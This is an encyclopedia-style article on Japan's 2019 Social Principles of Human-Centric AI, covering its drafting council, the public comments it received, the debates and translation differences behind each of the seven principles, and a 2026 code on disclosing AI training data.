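# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019)

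## Who wrote the principles and how the document is built

The *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* is a policy document on how Japan should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) and use it. A committee of ministers, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, adopted the Japanese original, *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), on 29 March 2019 as a non-binding text. The official English version is the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Seven principles form its core:

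- Human-centric use: AI must not infringe basic human rights, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
- Education and literacy: everyone has an equal chance to learn what AI does and where it fails.
- Privacy: personal data receives protection according to its importance and sensitivity.
- Security: society weighs AI's benefits against its risks and does not rely on one or a few systems.
- Fair competition: no country or company may exploit a dominant position in AI to gather data unfairly.
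- Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI must not lead to unjust discrimination, and people receive suitable explanations.
- Innovation: universities, companies and the state work together across borders, and the government reforms rules that stand in the way.

### The council and its draft

In April 2018, the Cabinet Office and five ministries created the Review Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, the expert body that wrote the text. Under its founding rules, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議 運営要綱* (2018), the council was to write principles that Japan could take into talks at the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The rules also referred members to domestic work: the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI development, the ethics code of Japan's AI research society, and principles that the business federation Keidanren was still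 preparing.

Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. His deputy was Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony's computer science laboratory and head of Keidanren's task force on AI principles. Eleven of the 25 members, including Kitano, held posts at companies such as Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data, Yahoo Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan Nipponkoa. Six were university academics and four came from public research institutes. The remaining four were a lawyer, a board member of the Japan Medical Association, the chairman of the Japan Deep Learning Association, and Noriko Kondo, who ran a study group on technology for older people. Kondo's group was the clearest example of a civil organisation on the council, which included no trade unions or consumer bodies.

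The council first met on 8 May 2018, according to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). By its eighth meeting, on 13 December, members had written most of the text themselves, in small teams. The Cabinet Office's minutes of that meeting, *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), show that Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University wrote the passage on people, for example, and that Koichi Hori and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo wrote the one on governance. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University who drafted the passage on social systems, remarked that the tone varied a good deal with the author.

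On 27 December the Review Council released its draft, *人間中心の AI 社会原則（案）*, and the public could comment from 15 January to 14 February 2019. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting that followed, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), record 115 comments, 23 from eight individuals and 92 from ten organisations. The organisations that the secretariat named at the meeting included Intel, IBM Japan, Fujitsu, Salesforce and two industry associations. The consultation did little to balance the council, where business was already the largest group.

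Many of the edits that followed were small. Intel asked the council to state that all five areas of social change in the document matter equally, and the final text includes that statement. Another commenter pointed out that the draft promised to help meet all 17 of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals but didn't address them all, and the council removed the number.

The council at first worked under a body for AI technology strategy. In December, Sudoh proposed moving it under the ministers' committee, which the Chief Cabinet Secretary chairs, because the principles were to become part of the national AI strategy. The move took effect in February 2019, when the council also dropped "Review" from its name. At the meeting of 28 February, an official said the purpose was to make the principles the unified view of the whole government. This was the council's last scheduled meeting.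 Several points were still open, so members authorised Sudoh and Kitano to settle them, with about a week for comments by e-mail.

### From three values to two sets of principles

The document starts with values, then describes a society that could live by them, and then sets out principles. The larger goal is Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future society in which AI, robots and connected devices serve both economic growth and social needs. It would follow the information society, which is called Society 4.0. The Cabinet Office's April 2019 slides, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について*, include examples such as robots and self-driving cars that help older and disabled people get around. The council's lawyer, Shinnosuke Fukuoka, warned in December that readers abroad would not know the term "Society 5.0". The published draft explains it in a footnote.

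Three values come first. *Dignity* means that people use AI as a tool to extend their abilities without depending on it too much, and that nobody uses it to control other people's behaviour. *Diversity and inclusion* means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being, and that society creates new value from their differences. *Sustainability* covers social disparities as well as climate change and other environmental problems.

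An earlier outline put happiness at the top, with five elements under it. At the seventh meeting, in November 2018, the secretariat explained the shorter list by saying that dignity concerns the individual, diversity and inclusion concern individuals living together, and sustainability adds the dimension of time (Cabinet Office, *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, 2018).

The next layer is the AI-Ready Society, in which people, firms and institutions have changed enough to use AI effectively and safely. The council sorted the necessary changes into five areas.

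- People understand AI's strengths and weaknesses, including the bias in its data, and enough of them can build and apply it.
- Social systems such as health care, finance, transport and energy adapt as AI develops, and share an infrastructure for data.
- The structure of industry allows flexible work, fair competition and investment in start-ups.
- Innovation systems let universities, companies and the public take part in research, with data that is usable, private and secure.
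- Governance brings many groups together to set rules, through law but also through companies' voluntary and technical measures.

Kondo told the December meeting that she found the phrase "AI-Ready Society" very hard to understand. An official replied that it conveyed the need for every field to change, and conceded that it might have no shared meaning abroad. The published draft explained the phrase only in passing, but a footnote in the final text gives examples: everyone has enough literacy to use AI at work and in daily life, companies plan on the assumption that they will use it, and information exists in a form that AI can analyse. The idea places much of the adjustment on schools, employers and ministries, though machines also have to become safe and reliable.

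The principles come only after this, in two sets for different audiences. Section 4.1 contains the seven principles that the council wrote for society and, in the English wording, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies". In Section 4.2, which is two short paragraphs long, the council calls on AI developers and business operators to set their own R&D and Utilization Principles and follow them.

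The imbalance was deliberate. Hirano pointed out in November that a panel at the communications ministry, also under Sudoh, had already spent a year or two on rules for developers, and that the council could not go deeper in the time it had. Kitano agreed, saying that many bodies had debated such rules and a rough consensus existed, whereas principles for society were the original part of the work.

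Readers who miss this division will misread the seven principles. The principle of fair competition, for instance, describes a society in which dominant companies do not collect data unfairly. Achieving that is a task for a parliament or a competition authority, and the principle is not in itself an instruction to companies. The newspaper *Nikkei* got this wrong before the draft was out. On 27 November 2018 it reported on its front page that the core of the plan was to make companies accountable, and mentioned legislation. Sudoh told the next meeting that neither the council's leadership nor the government had any such intention. Fukuoka concluded that people tend to read the council's ideals as duties for themselves.

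The division between the two sets is not strict, because the seven principles are addressed mainly to the state but also to others. In them, the council requires "each stakeholder" to handle personal data in certain ways and describes what AI developers should learn.

### Why the council did not define AI

The document does not define AI, and it covers "highly complex information systems in general", a wider scope than most readers would expect. Preferred Networks, an AI company with a member on the council, raised the problem at the very start. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), it argued that what counts as AI changes over time. Search algorithms and parsing were once AI research and are now ordinary computing, and the company expected the same to happen to machine learning. It said that if the council meant intelligent information systems in general, it should specify which systems it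 had in mind in each discussion, because the substance of the debate would depend on that.

Kitano gave the December meeting two reasons for leaving the term "AI" open. The first was that no clear definition exists, and whatever people call AI more or less becomes AI. The second was that engineers usually build AI into larger systems. If the principles covered only AI as such, every system owner could claim that their system was not AI, which would lead to a pointless dispute over labels. Sudoh added that OECD experts had considered a long list of definitions and could not agree either. Nakagawa was less sure, and wondered whether the council should keep one of the two ideas in "autonomous and intelligent systems", a phrase the engineers' association IEEE used.

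The council kept a broad definition of "AI", which in the published draft means highly complex information systems in general. Several commenters objected that this was too broad and vague, and asked for a more concrete definition. The secretariat proposed no change because the council had already debated the point at length.

Nakagawa partly agreed with the critics. He recalled that an early version had centred on systems that learn from data, and that Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks had objected that this would leave out programs such as AlphaGo, which can improve by playing against themselves. The wider wording included such programs, but now it covered everything. Shinichi Urakawa of Sompo suggested borrowing from the European Union's expert group, which described AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting. Kitano answered that the boundary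 of "intelligent behaviour" is also unclear. The council could either explain its intention better or move towards the European wording. He also saw a case for leaving the text unchanged, because almost every advanced system would soon contain some AI.

The final text keeps the same scope but defends it at much greater length. The council cites the European definition of AI and an American one, finds both ambiguous, and concludes that a stricter definition would not be appropriate for now. It then assumes that AI, or another technology with equivalent features and problems, is widely used in highly complex information systems, and applies the principles to all such systems.

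The council's approach covers even programs that few people would call AI. Suppose a city calculates child-care fees with a program in which programmers wrote every rule by hand, so that nothing in it learns from data. A wrong income record can still produce a wrong fee, and parents may have no way of seeing why. The program shares some of the problems that the principles address, and it is sensible to include it because parents deserve fair treatment and an explanation whichever technique the city uses. But the sixth principle also calls for explaining that AI is in use, so the city would have to describe a table of fees as AI.

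It is also hard to tell whether the program is "highly complex", since the council set no threshold. The definition avoids the vague word "intelligent" but relies on "complex", which is also vague. Preferred Networks' advice to specify the systems under discussion each time would have helped, but the seven principles refer to "AI" throughout. This matters little in a non-binding statement, but a law with fines would need a clearer threshold.

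The Japanese and English versions differ on how AI relates to highly complex systems. In the Japanese, the council regards highly complex systems in general as having AI's features and problems, without sorting them into AI and non-AI. In the Cabinet Office's English, the council regards AI "as" such systems. The English keeps a definition from the December draft that the council had since replaced.

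The passage on the five areas of change has a similar translation slip. The Japanese text calls for thought about what people, institutions and industry should become as technology advances. The English version reads "we are advancing technological developments" in those areas, which nearly reverses the emphasis.

The English version omits one footnote, in which the council lists concerns on which the European experts had not reached agreement: identifying people without their consent, hiding from people that they are dealing with an AI system, scoring citizens without their consent, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers. The council wrote that Japan should also examine these as needed.

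## Human-centric use, education, privacy and security

### Human-centric use

The first principle prohibits using AI in ways that infringe the fundamental human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Its other provisions are mostly milder. AI should extend people's abilities and help them pursue their own idea of well-being. People have to decide for themselves how to use it, and everyone involved should make systems easy to use, so that those with little access to information or technology benefit too. The council calls it only "desirable" to introduce literacy education and similar safeguards against depending too much on AI or using it to manipulate other people's decisions. The principle therefore gives little basis for objecting to an app that wears shoppers down until they buy something, unless the pressure infringes a right.

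According to the Cabinet Office's December minutes, the secretariat's first version of the prohibition listed values such as freedom, equality and fairness. Hori replaced the list with a reference to the constitution, because a reader might conclude that AI could infringe anything not listed. Sudoh then added "of Japan" to make clear whose constitution it was. Kitano said that Japan's constitution is almost impossible to amend, so the principle might not cover rights that people came to recognise later.

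Ohya, the law professor, offered two options. The council could write "the constitution and international standards". Readers in each country would think of their own constitution, while the international human rights covenants would set a common minimum and cover privacy, which Japan's constitution does not list. Or the council could write "fundamental human rights" and name no source. That would fit the idea that rights exist before any state grants them, and it would cause fewer arguments, but a government might then claim that preserving national unity was a human right. Hori wanted the first version. Fukuoka, the lawyer, leaned towards the second, because some constitutions are bad. If one denied freedom of religion, the principle would allow AI that did the same. He thought the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a better reference than any national constitution.

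The council chose the first version. It answers Fukuoka only if the international standards apply even where a constitution falls short, which is how Ohya explained them. The English version also has a small problem, because "the Constitution", capitalized in a Japanese government document, seems to mean Japan's. Japanese has no articles, so a Canadian can read the Japanese word for "constitution" as referring to Canada's, as Ohya intended.

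The principle warns against over-dependence rather than dependence. Nakagawa had asked for the same qualification in the passage on dignity, arguing that people cannot avoid depending on AI. In the public consultation, the information-law institute JILIS went further and asked why AI should be singled out when society already depends on technology. The council did not answer, and it did not suggest where dependence becomes excessive. A driver who can't get home without navigation software has perhaps lost little, but a doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided has lost a skill that patients may one day need. The government still took up the phrase, and the Cabinet Office's April 2019 slides describe all seven principles as aiming at a society that uses AI without depending on it too much.

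The Japanese and English versions differ on responsibility. In the Japanese, those who develop, provide and use AI should divide responsibility for its results appropriately, depending on the problem. The English makes "the appropriate stakeholders" responsible and doesn't mention dividing responsibility. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour. The developer trained it on poor scans, the supplier installed it on the wrong type of scanner, and the doctor ignored a warning. Someone reading the Japanese would ask how much responsibility each of them should bear, but the English might lead a reader to look for a single "appropriate" party. Neither version explains how to work out the shares. The electronics industry association JEITA asked for wording that would keep too much responsibility from falling on any one party, but the council did not change the sentence.

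The phrase "human-centred" also had critics. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, a council member, told a UNESCO forum on AI in Africa, held in Marrakesh in December 2018, that some people think humans have damaged their surroundings so badly because they put themselves at the centre. He preferred "human-oriented AI society", with future generations particularly in mind. JEITA made a similar point in a public comment collected by the Cabinet Office. It wrote that the phrase reassures people who fear machines but can mislead when humans are compared with other living things or the environment, and suggested a footnote on the first page. The council kept the phrase and added no footnote, although its value of sustainability partly addresses the concern.

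### Human intervention and the deferred concerns

JEITA also proposed letting people intervene in automated systems where the maturity of the technology and its effect on society warranted it. The secretariat liked the idea and drafted a line about designing systems so that a person can step in and make a judgment. An official compared it to the stop button in the European expert group's draft guidelines.

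The members turned it down on 28 February 2019. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Kitano argued that where a system reliably outperforms people, a human in the loop makes the results worse, and that requiring one could mean accepting avoidable deaths. Hori cited research on avoiding aircraft collisions in which AI usually outperformed the human. Yutaka Hattori of the Japan Medical Association expected similar cases in medicine. Nakagawa saw a cultural difference, saying that Europeans still believe people can fully control AI as a tool, while the Japanese approach was to work with it towards a good result.

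Kitano's argument is a good one against requiring a person to always intervene, but JEITA had proposed a weaker rule that depended on how mature the technology was. Under that rule, a proven collision-avoidance system could have run without a pilot's approval, while a new system for refusing welfare claims could not. Kitano briefly suggested a separate item on allowing intervention in some situations, but nobody took it up. The idea returned in August 2019, when the communications ministry's AI Network Society panel listed the intervention of human judgement under "proper use" in its guidance for users, *ＡＩ利活用原則の各論点に対する詳説*.

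Its absence matters most for the concerns that the council put off in a footnote to the Japanese text. The published draft had no such footnote, and the English version omits it, so foreign readers may assume that the principles already settle these matters. The principles partly settle some of them. An AI system that hides that it is AI conflicts with the sixth principle, which calls for telling people that AI is in use. The principles are less clear about scoring citizens. If a city ranked residents by their payment records and gave those at the bottom slower service, a resident could invoke the third principle, which forbids infringing people's freedom, dignity or equality and covers government use. But the council did not say whether scoring people without their consent, or using a camera to identify everyone who walks past, is itself an infringement.

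Autonomous weapons show a weakness in the first principle, which says that people must decide how to use AI. A commander who launches a weapon that then picks its own targets has, in one sense, decided how to use it. The principle would rule this out only if people had to decide on each attack, and the council had declined to require human judgement inside the system. Deferring the question was reasonable, since the European experts had not agreed on it either, but it would have helped to tell English-language readers that it had been deferred.

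### Education and literacy

The second principle sets different expectations for four groups. Policymakers and managers who deal with AI must understand it accurately and have the knowledge and ethics to use it properly, keeping in mind that it is complex and that people may misuse it. The council only hopes that users will understand AI in general terms and be able to use it correctly. Developers need the technical basics, and it is also important for them to learn about business models, social science and ethics.

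The draft the council discussed in December already had separate expectations for users and developers. Maruyama of Preferred Networks pointed out that some people need to know more than the general public, and asked the council to expect more of policymakers in particular. He also wanted researchers to have some grounding in the liberal arts. JEITA worried that "accurate understanding" might oblige a chief executive to learn algorithms, and asked for an example of the level required, which the council didn't provide. A sensible reading is that a manager should know enough to ask what data a system was trained on and when it fails, because the decision to buy it depends on the answers.

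The rest of the principle concerns schools and adult education. Everyone should have an equal chance to learn, from early childhood through to retraining for workers and older people. The council wants anyone to be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, across Japan's divide between humanities ("literature" in the English version) and science students. Lessons should cover bias in data, fairness, privacy, security and the limits of the technology. An organisation that asked for anonymity had proposed including security and the technology's limits, along with ways to prevent excessive trust in automated decisions. Members cut the point about trust because they thought pupils who learn the limits of AI also learn not to trust it too far.

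The Japanese text says that the burden of education should not be pushed onto the government and teachers alone, and that companies and citizens should also take the initiative. The English version's wording, "to work independently with private enterprises and citizens", makes it unclear who is supposed to act. Intel instead wanted the government to lead and to draw up a curriculum with industry and academia. One member of the public, who sympathised with overworked teachers, asked which government office the council thought was at risk of being overburdened.

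In the consultation, JILIS objected that the principle addresses people who build, manage or use AI, but not those affected by other people's AI. It argued that schools teach the rules of the road to pedestrians as well as drivers. The promise of equal education does include such people, but the council did not work out what they in particular should learn. Another commenter doubted that literacy was the answer, arguing that people need less knowledge to operate machines as they become easier to use, and that ordinary users will never understand the expertise that companies hold. Because users can only trust these companies, the commenter thought the duty should fall on the companies. This is too pessimistic about education, because someone who knows that data can be biased is more likely to question a refusal. But the commenter is right that knowing a decision may be wrong does not help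 much if nobody has to reconsider it.

The education principle makes its largest promise about retraining but gives the least detail on it. In December, Sudoh told the council that lorry drivers would probably disappear, though not soon, and Kitano asked where people in simple jobs would go, since they could not suddenly become AI specialists. The principle offers a 50-year-old driver a chance to study, but does not mention what he would live on meanwhile or whether an employer would want him afterwards. A commenter raised both problems, suggested a trial of basic income, and wondered whether retraining could keep up with the technology. IBM Japan asked whether the government meant to certify skills or make training compulsory, and the council left that to later policy.

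### Privacy

The third principle starts from the observation that data about what people do can reveal their politics, finances and tastes with high accuracy, even if they never disclosed them. A seemingly harmless record of train journeys, for example, can show that a passenger attends every rally of the same party. The council concluded that such data may need more care than ordinary personal information. The Japanese text uses one term for "personal data" in a broad sense and another for the "personal information" that Japan's privacy law protects. The English text uses "personal data" for both, which makes the comparison hard to follow.

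The principles require each stakeholder to handle personal data so that nobody is harmed by its being spread or used in ways they did not want. AI that uses personal data should include ways to keep it accurate and legitimate, and to give people a substantial say in how their data is handled. The degree of protection depends on how important and sensitive the data is, with beliefs, medical history and criminal records needing the most and semi-public facts the least. The council left the balance between use and protection to culture and common understanding.

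An earlier version was stricter, requiring that people *must* be able to take a substantial part in any AI system using their data. Fukuoka thought companies would take this as a legal duty and asked what it would mean for targeted advertising. He said that even the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only lets people object to automated decisions or refuse to be subject to them. Ohya, who shared responsibility for the passage, replied that he had meant something far weaker than the GDPR. He had written "involvement" rather than "control" or "consent", and footnotes explained that a parent could act for a baby, or a group for its members. Kitano answered that nobody reads footnotes and that the main text would circulate without them.

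Not every company wanted a weaker text. Urakawa said his insurance firm regarded customers' data as belonging to the customers and was preparing internal rules close to the European level. Nakagawa, who had hoped to hint at a right to take one's data elsewhere, suggested as a compromise that the duty apply only to the parts of the data that concern privacy. The published draft adopted this, changed "must" to "should", and dropped the footnotes, leaving "substantial" involvement unexplained. The compromise is partly lost in the English version, where the duty of accuracy covers personal data in general.

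The same anonymous consultation document, or one like it, gave the council a useful comparison.

An organisation that asked for anonymity argued that a system recommending books from someone's taste in novels need not be as accurate as one estimating whether a borrower will default on a loan. This was almost certainly the organisation that had proposed teaching the limits of AI, since the collection of comments lists only one that asked for anonymity. The council responded by adding the words "according to importance and sensitivity" to the opening of the principle. The software trade group BSA similarly argued that rules should depend more on the risk of harm than on the type of data. The council also accepted part of this, adding that where AI may increase the risk of harming individuals, society should prepare technical and other measures.

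BSA's approach fits the comparison better. Suppose a bank finds that people who read certain novels repay their loans less often, and uses this to set interest rates. A list of novels ranks low on any scale of sensitivity, but the bank uses it to judge someone's finances. The two systems differ in how their errors affect the person, which sensitivity alone does not capture.

The privacy principle explicitly covers the state, and one commenter applied it to the Cabinet Office's own consultation form, which required a home address although an e-mail address would have been enough to contact people. The commenter took this as a sign that the office thought little about privacy, and called for stronger enforcement, such as financial penalties.

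### Security

The fourth principle is addressed to society as a whole. AI automates many systems and makes them safer, but it brings new risks. Society should weigh these benefits and risks so that overall safety and sustainability improve. It must support research on the risks, from quick fixes to a deep understanding of how AI works, and manage them, including through cybersecurity. It must not rely on just one or a few AI systems.

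The council acknowledged that, at least with any technology now conceivable, it is impossible for AI to always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Apple, advised against such absolute statements and proposed that there "may be circumstances" in which AI cannot respond appropriately. The secretariat softened the text, but Tomoyuki Higuchi, who headed the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, objected that the sentence was meant to stop people from playing down AI's faults and using it beyond its abilities. Kitano agreed, and the council restored the original wording.

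The English version softens the Japanese statement about AI's limits. It says it is "not always possible" for AI to respond appropriately, and it limits this statement to "currently available technologies". The Japanese also covers technology that people can foresee but have not yet built, so a company could not avoid the statement merely by releasing a better model. The English version also says that AI "greatly" improves safety, but the Japanese has no equivalent of "greatly".

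The admission also weakens the council's case, made at the same meeting, against designing in human intervention. Hori's collision-avoidance systems may beat pilots in most encounters, but such results are a poor guide to rare events, and an attacker will look for situations that the tests missed. A person may do no better, particularly with only seconds to react, but the council's own reasoning called for considering human intervention system by system.

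The warning about relying on too few AIs puzzled several readers. JEITA asked for the reason behind it, and another commenter took it for a warning against dependence on one supplier, which would belong under fair competition. Maruyama had given a better reason in December, saying that a sustainable society has to keep going when the information systems it depends on fail. A member of the public said such a failure might happen because many copies of the same AI, given the same data, will all react at once, like passengers who all move to the same side of a boat and risk capsizing it. The same commenter proposed a separate principle of AI diversity, with limits on how many systems in a field could share an algorithm, and another principle against loops in which AIs trigger each other faster than people can follow. The secretariat considered both ideas already covered.

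The warning only loosely covers products that share an underlying model. Suppose ten hospitals buy emergency-triage software from ten companies that all built on the same model. If we count suppliers, the hospitals rely on ten AIs, but a flaw in the model could affect all of them on the same night. The warning's purpose suggests counting models instead. The English text refers to "types" of AI, which might even mean that ten separately built models count as one if they use the same technique. The commenter's limits would have forced the council to choose how to count, though a fixed cap could also make hospitals use a worse system for the sake of variety.

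Security and safety overlap in this principle. Security is protection against deliberate harm, while safety also covers accidents. A self-driving car that misreads a snow-covered sign has a safety problem. If someone has put a sticker on the sign to fool the car, it is also a security problem. The secretariat suggested adding "security by design", which means building in protection from the start. Nakagawa thought this too narrow and said the idea was closer to safety by design. The final text includes neither phrase, but the council made clear that it meant both security and safety by naming rare events alongside attacks.

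## Fair competition, fairness and accountability, and innovation

### Fair competition

The fifth principle calls for fair competition so that people can start new businesses, the economy keeps growing and society finds answers to its problems. Under this principle, society must not let a country that holds most of the resources for AI use that position to gather data unfairly or infringe sovereignty, or let a company in that position gather data or compete unfairly. The council did not list these resources, but data, computing power and skilled engineers are the obvious ones.

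In a comment collected by the Cabinet Office, JEITA suggested merging the two statements, and its merged version left out unfair competition. The council was right to keep them apart, because the remedies differ. If a company makes small shops hand over their customers' purchase histories to use its sales-forecasting software, a competition authority can investigate and order it to stop. But if a government orders the data centres on its soil to hand over foreign patients' records, no competition authority can stop it. Other countries would need a treaty, or would have to keep the records elsewhere.

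JILIS thought the principle was aimed at China and "GAFA" (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), and asked the council to make clear that it was addressing the whole world. When Kitano presented Keidanren's AI strategy at the meeting of 28 February 2019, he said the GAFA companies would move from the internet into physical industries, where Japanese firms had a chance to win. BSA, which worried about closed markets, wanted governments to keep AI-specific rules out of competition policy and never to use privacy or security rules as disguised trade barriers.

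The most important edit to this principle replaced "through" with "even if". In the published draft, the council rejected a society in which abuse comes about "through" the concentration of AI resources. JEITA pointed out that this seemed to rule out concentration as well as abuse, and proposed rejecting abuse "even if" resources are concentrated. Kitano agreed, and nobody objected.

The final wording therefore does not cover concentration itself. A company may train the best model because it owns the most computers, and the principle applies only if it abuses that lead. Competition law often draws a similar line. However, a regulator who wanted to block a merger before any abuse occurred could have cited the draft, and the final text offers less support. This matters because smaller rivals may close before anyone proves abuse.

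The principle's last clause partly makes up for this, because it concerns outcomes and does not depend on abuse. Under it, the use of AI must not produce a society in which wealth and influence lean unduly and excessively towards some groups. Suppose a dozen haulage firms, none of them dominant, compete fairly and replace all their drivers with self-driving lorries, and the owners keep the entire gain. The clause could still apply. The council did not say how much inequality is excessive. The Cabinet Office's English version weakens "must not" to "should not", but it also broadens the clause slightly by dropping "excessively".

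One public commenter noted that if several competitors let AI set their prices, the systems may all arrive at the same high price without anyone having agreed on it. Antitrust law is hard to apply in such cases because it is aimed at collusion. The commenter thought the problem more likely where rivals buy the same algorithm from a large technology company, since few firms have the staff to write their own. For example, ten hotels that rent the same pricing program could charge guests as much as a cartel would, even though none of them is dominant. The final text of the principle calls for a fair competitive environment, but its specific clauses on unfair competition cover only dominant companies.

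The same commenter feared that the principles themselves would help large companies, because judging people individually rather than by crude categories takes advanced software that few firms own. Smaller firms might drop out as a result. The commenter suggested requiring the software's owners to license it for a fee, as holders of patents essential to a technical standard do. The council did not take up the suggestion.

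### Fairness, accountability and transparency

Fair competition protects rivals and markets, while the sixth principle protects people. English uses "fair" for both, but Japanese uses *kōsei* for competition and *kōhei* for the treatment of people. A market can have either kind of fairness without the other. For example, ten banks may compete fiercely and all refuse loans to foreigners, while a monopoly bank may treat every customer alike.

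The council's wording shows how fairness, transparency and accountability differ, though it did not formally define them. Fairness requires that nobody suffer unjust discrimination because of race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs, religion or other background, or treatment that offends human dignity. Transparency means people can see how a decision is made, and accountability means someone has to explain the result. For example, a landlord whose software openly rejects every foreign tenant is transparent but unfair, while a company that publishes how its software works is still not accountable if nobody there answers complaints about particular results.

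According to the final Japanese text, people must be able to obtain suitable explanations of matters such as:

- the fact that AI is in use
- how those responsible obtain and use the data
- how they make sure that the results are appropriate.

The list is open-ended but does not mention the reasons for an individual decision. The principle also calls for open dialogue where necessary, so that people can understand and judge what AI proposes, and for ways to ensure trust in AI, its data and its algorithms. The council added algorithms to the draft, which had mentioned only AI and its data.

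Companies objected to the duty to explain. Fujitsu feared that readers would take "must" as an obligation on developers, and that demanding too much of every service would slow the spread of AI. BSA called the passage "overly prescriptive", although the English draft it quoted used "should" rather than "must". It argued that software recommending restaurants needs little explanation, but that people rightly expect far more when AI affects their access to credit or housing. It also warned that explaining too much about a fraud detection system could help fraudsters evade it.

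The secretariat kept "must" but proposed adding a mechanism to make results appropriate and reliable for the use. Nakagawa agreed that a system affecting someone's body or property needs more care than one that awards a few loyalty points. Hori objected that the proposed wording muddled the logic of the passage, in which good explanations create trust. He suggested a smaller change, and the final text requires explanations to suit "the use and the situation", where the draft had said only "the situation".

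This was a sensible result, because the draft already let explanations vary, as the critics rightly wanted, and the three listed items are modest. A bank can tell customers that it uses AI to detect fraud, and that staff review blocked payments, without revealing which patterns trigger an alert. The council kept "must" in Japanese, but the English version says that explanations "should be given", so readers abroad see the weaker verb that Fujitsu and BSA might have preferred.

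The Japanese word for accountability, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means only a duty to explain, not a duty to compensate. The secretariat told the February meeting that the European Union's draft ethics guidelines gave examples of what accountability could involve, including payment and apology, and thought Japan could learn from this. The council added neither, so a company could meet the sixth principle's duty to explain a harmful mistake without compensating anyone. The first principle, which says that those involved should share responsibility for results, comes closer to addressing who pays.

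### A rejected job applicant

Recruitment is one area where the principle can help people. Nakagawa told the February meeting that employers were increasingly using AI in hiring and that the council should keep this in mind, but the final text does not mention hiring. Later that year, the magazine *Works* warned that AI could reinforce discrimination or create new kinds, and noted that serious discussion of rules for personnel departments had not begun.

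Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job. The employer's software, trained on the people it hired in the past, ranks her near the bottom, and a recruiter rejects her without reading her application. In the Japanese text, the council wants to prevent unjust discrimination against people as a result of AI's use, which clearly covers her. The English opening protects "people who use AI", which, taken literally, means the employer rather than her. A later clause in the English version covers her by saying that all people are treated fairly, but someone who read only the opening could easily think she was left out.

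The council rejected unjust discrimination "on the grounds of" age, among other things, so ranking a job applicant low simply because she is 52 would conflict with the principle. A harder case is software that isn't given her age but marks down anyone who graduated before 2000. Her graduation year reveals her age almost exactly, so it would be a poor excuse for the employer to say that age was not the ground. But the council did not say how to treat such substitutes, and many are less obvious than this one.

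The rejected applicant should also be able to learn that software screened her, whether it used anything besides her application, and how the employer checks its results. A good explanation of those checks might compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants. She may still not find out why she was rejected, since the list doesn't include reasons for individual decisions. The requirement to suit the explanation to the use helps her here, because missing out on a job matters more than getting a bad restaurant recommendation. Even if the employer admits that the ranking was wrong, the sixth principle doesn't give her a new interview or compensation, which she would have to seek under other law.

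Another commenter proposed that employers and workers discuss AI together wherever a company uses it. This would help her if she already worked there, but applicants take no part in such talks. The council wrote that people must receive fair treatment under AI's "design concept". JILIS thought developers might then be blamed for uses they could not foresee, and preferred wording about how society uses AI. The council kept "design concept", though JILIS's wording would have suited this case better because the employer chose to reject people without reading their applications.

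### The 2026 code on training data

In August 2026, the government issued more specific guidance on one item on the list, how companies obtain and use data, in a draft code for companies that offer generative AI under Japan's AI Act of 2025. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reported that the code asks companies to publish an overview of the programs they use to collect data online, and to avoid pirate sites. Under certain conditions, they should also tell rights holders and users who ask whether copyrighted works are in the training data. For example, a manga artist could ask if she were preparing a lawsuit over an AI image she had found online that resembled her work.

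The code is non-binding and carries no penalties, but companies that do not comply are asked to explain why. It covers overseas companies that provide AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the government had adopted the code by 1 September. The government planned to accept companies' responses from the autumn and to publish a list of those that comply, with links to their disclosures. Many people in Japan doubted that large foreign companies would take part.

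The artist has a clearer route to information under the code than the bookkeeper has under the principles, because the code specifies who may ask, what they may ask and when. But it does not require companies to disclose trade secrets or security information, and a company may well regard the contents of its training data as a trade secret. The published list could put some pressure on companies that care about their reputation in Japan, but it will do little about a company that would rather explain its refusal than help someone sue it.

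### Innovation

The seventh principle calls for cooperation across borders, sectors and backgrounds, with universities, research institutes and companies working together as equals and staff moving easily between them. The Japanese phrase for this cooperation includes the public, but the English version mentions only industry, academia and government. The council also wanted researchers in different countries to share computers and fast networks.

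JEITA remarked that much of this would apply to any technology. The exception is "AI engineering", by which the council meant methods for developing, testing and operating AI, checking its quality and reliability, and collecting and maintaining data efficiently. The other principles depend on this work because, for example, the bookkeeper's employer cannot explain how it keeps its rankings appropriate if nobody knows how to test them. JILIS argued that engineering was not enough, and the council added the study of ethics and economics.

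The longest dispute over this principle was about data. In the draft, the council wanted an environment where people in different countries could use data "mutually", with privacy and security ensured and no monopoly. Intel and BSA wanted a clearer commitment to letting data move freely across borders, and the secretariat proposed that data should "circulate" across them. Nakagawa objected that the government might end up contradicting its own privacy law, which does not allow personal data to flow freely abroad because the receiving country must protect it as well as Japan does.

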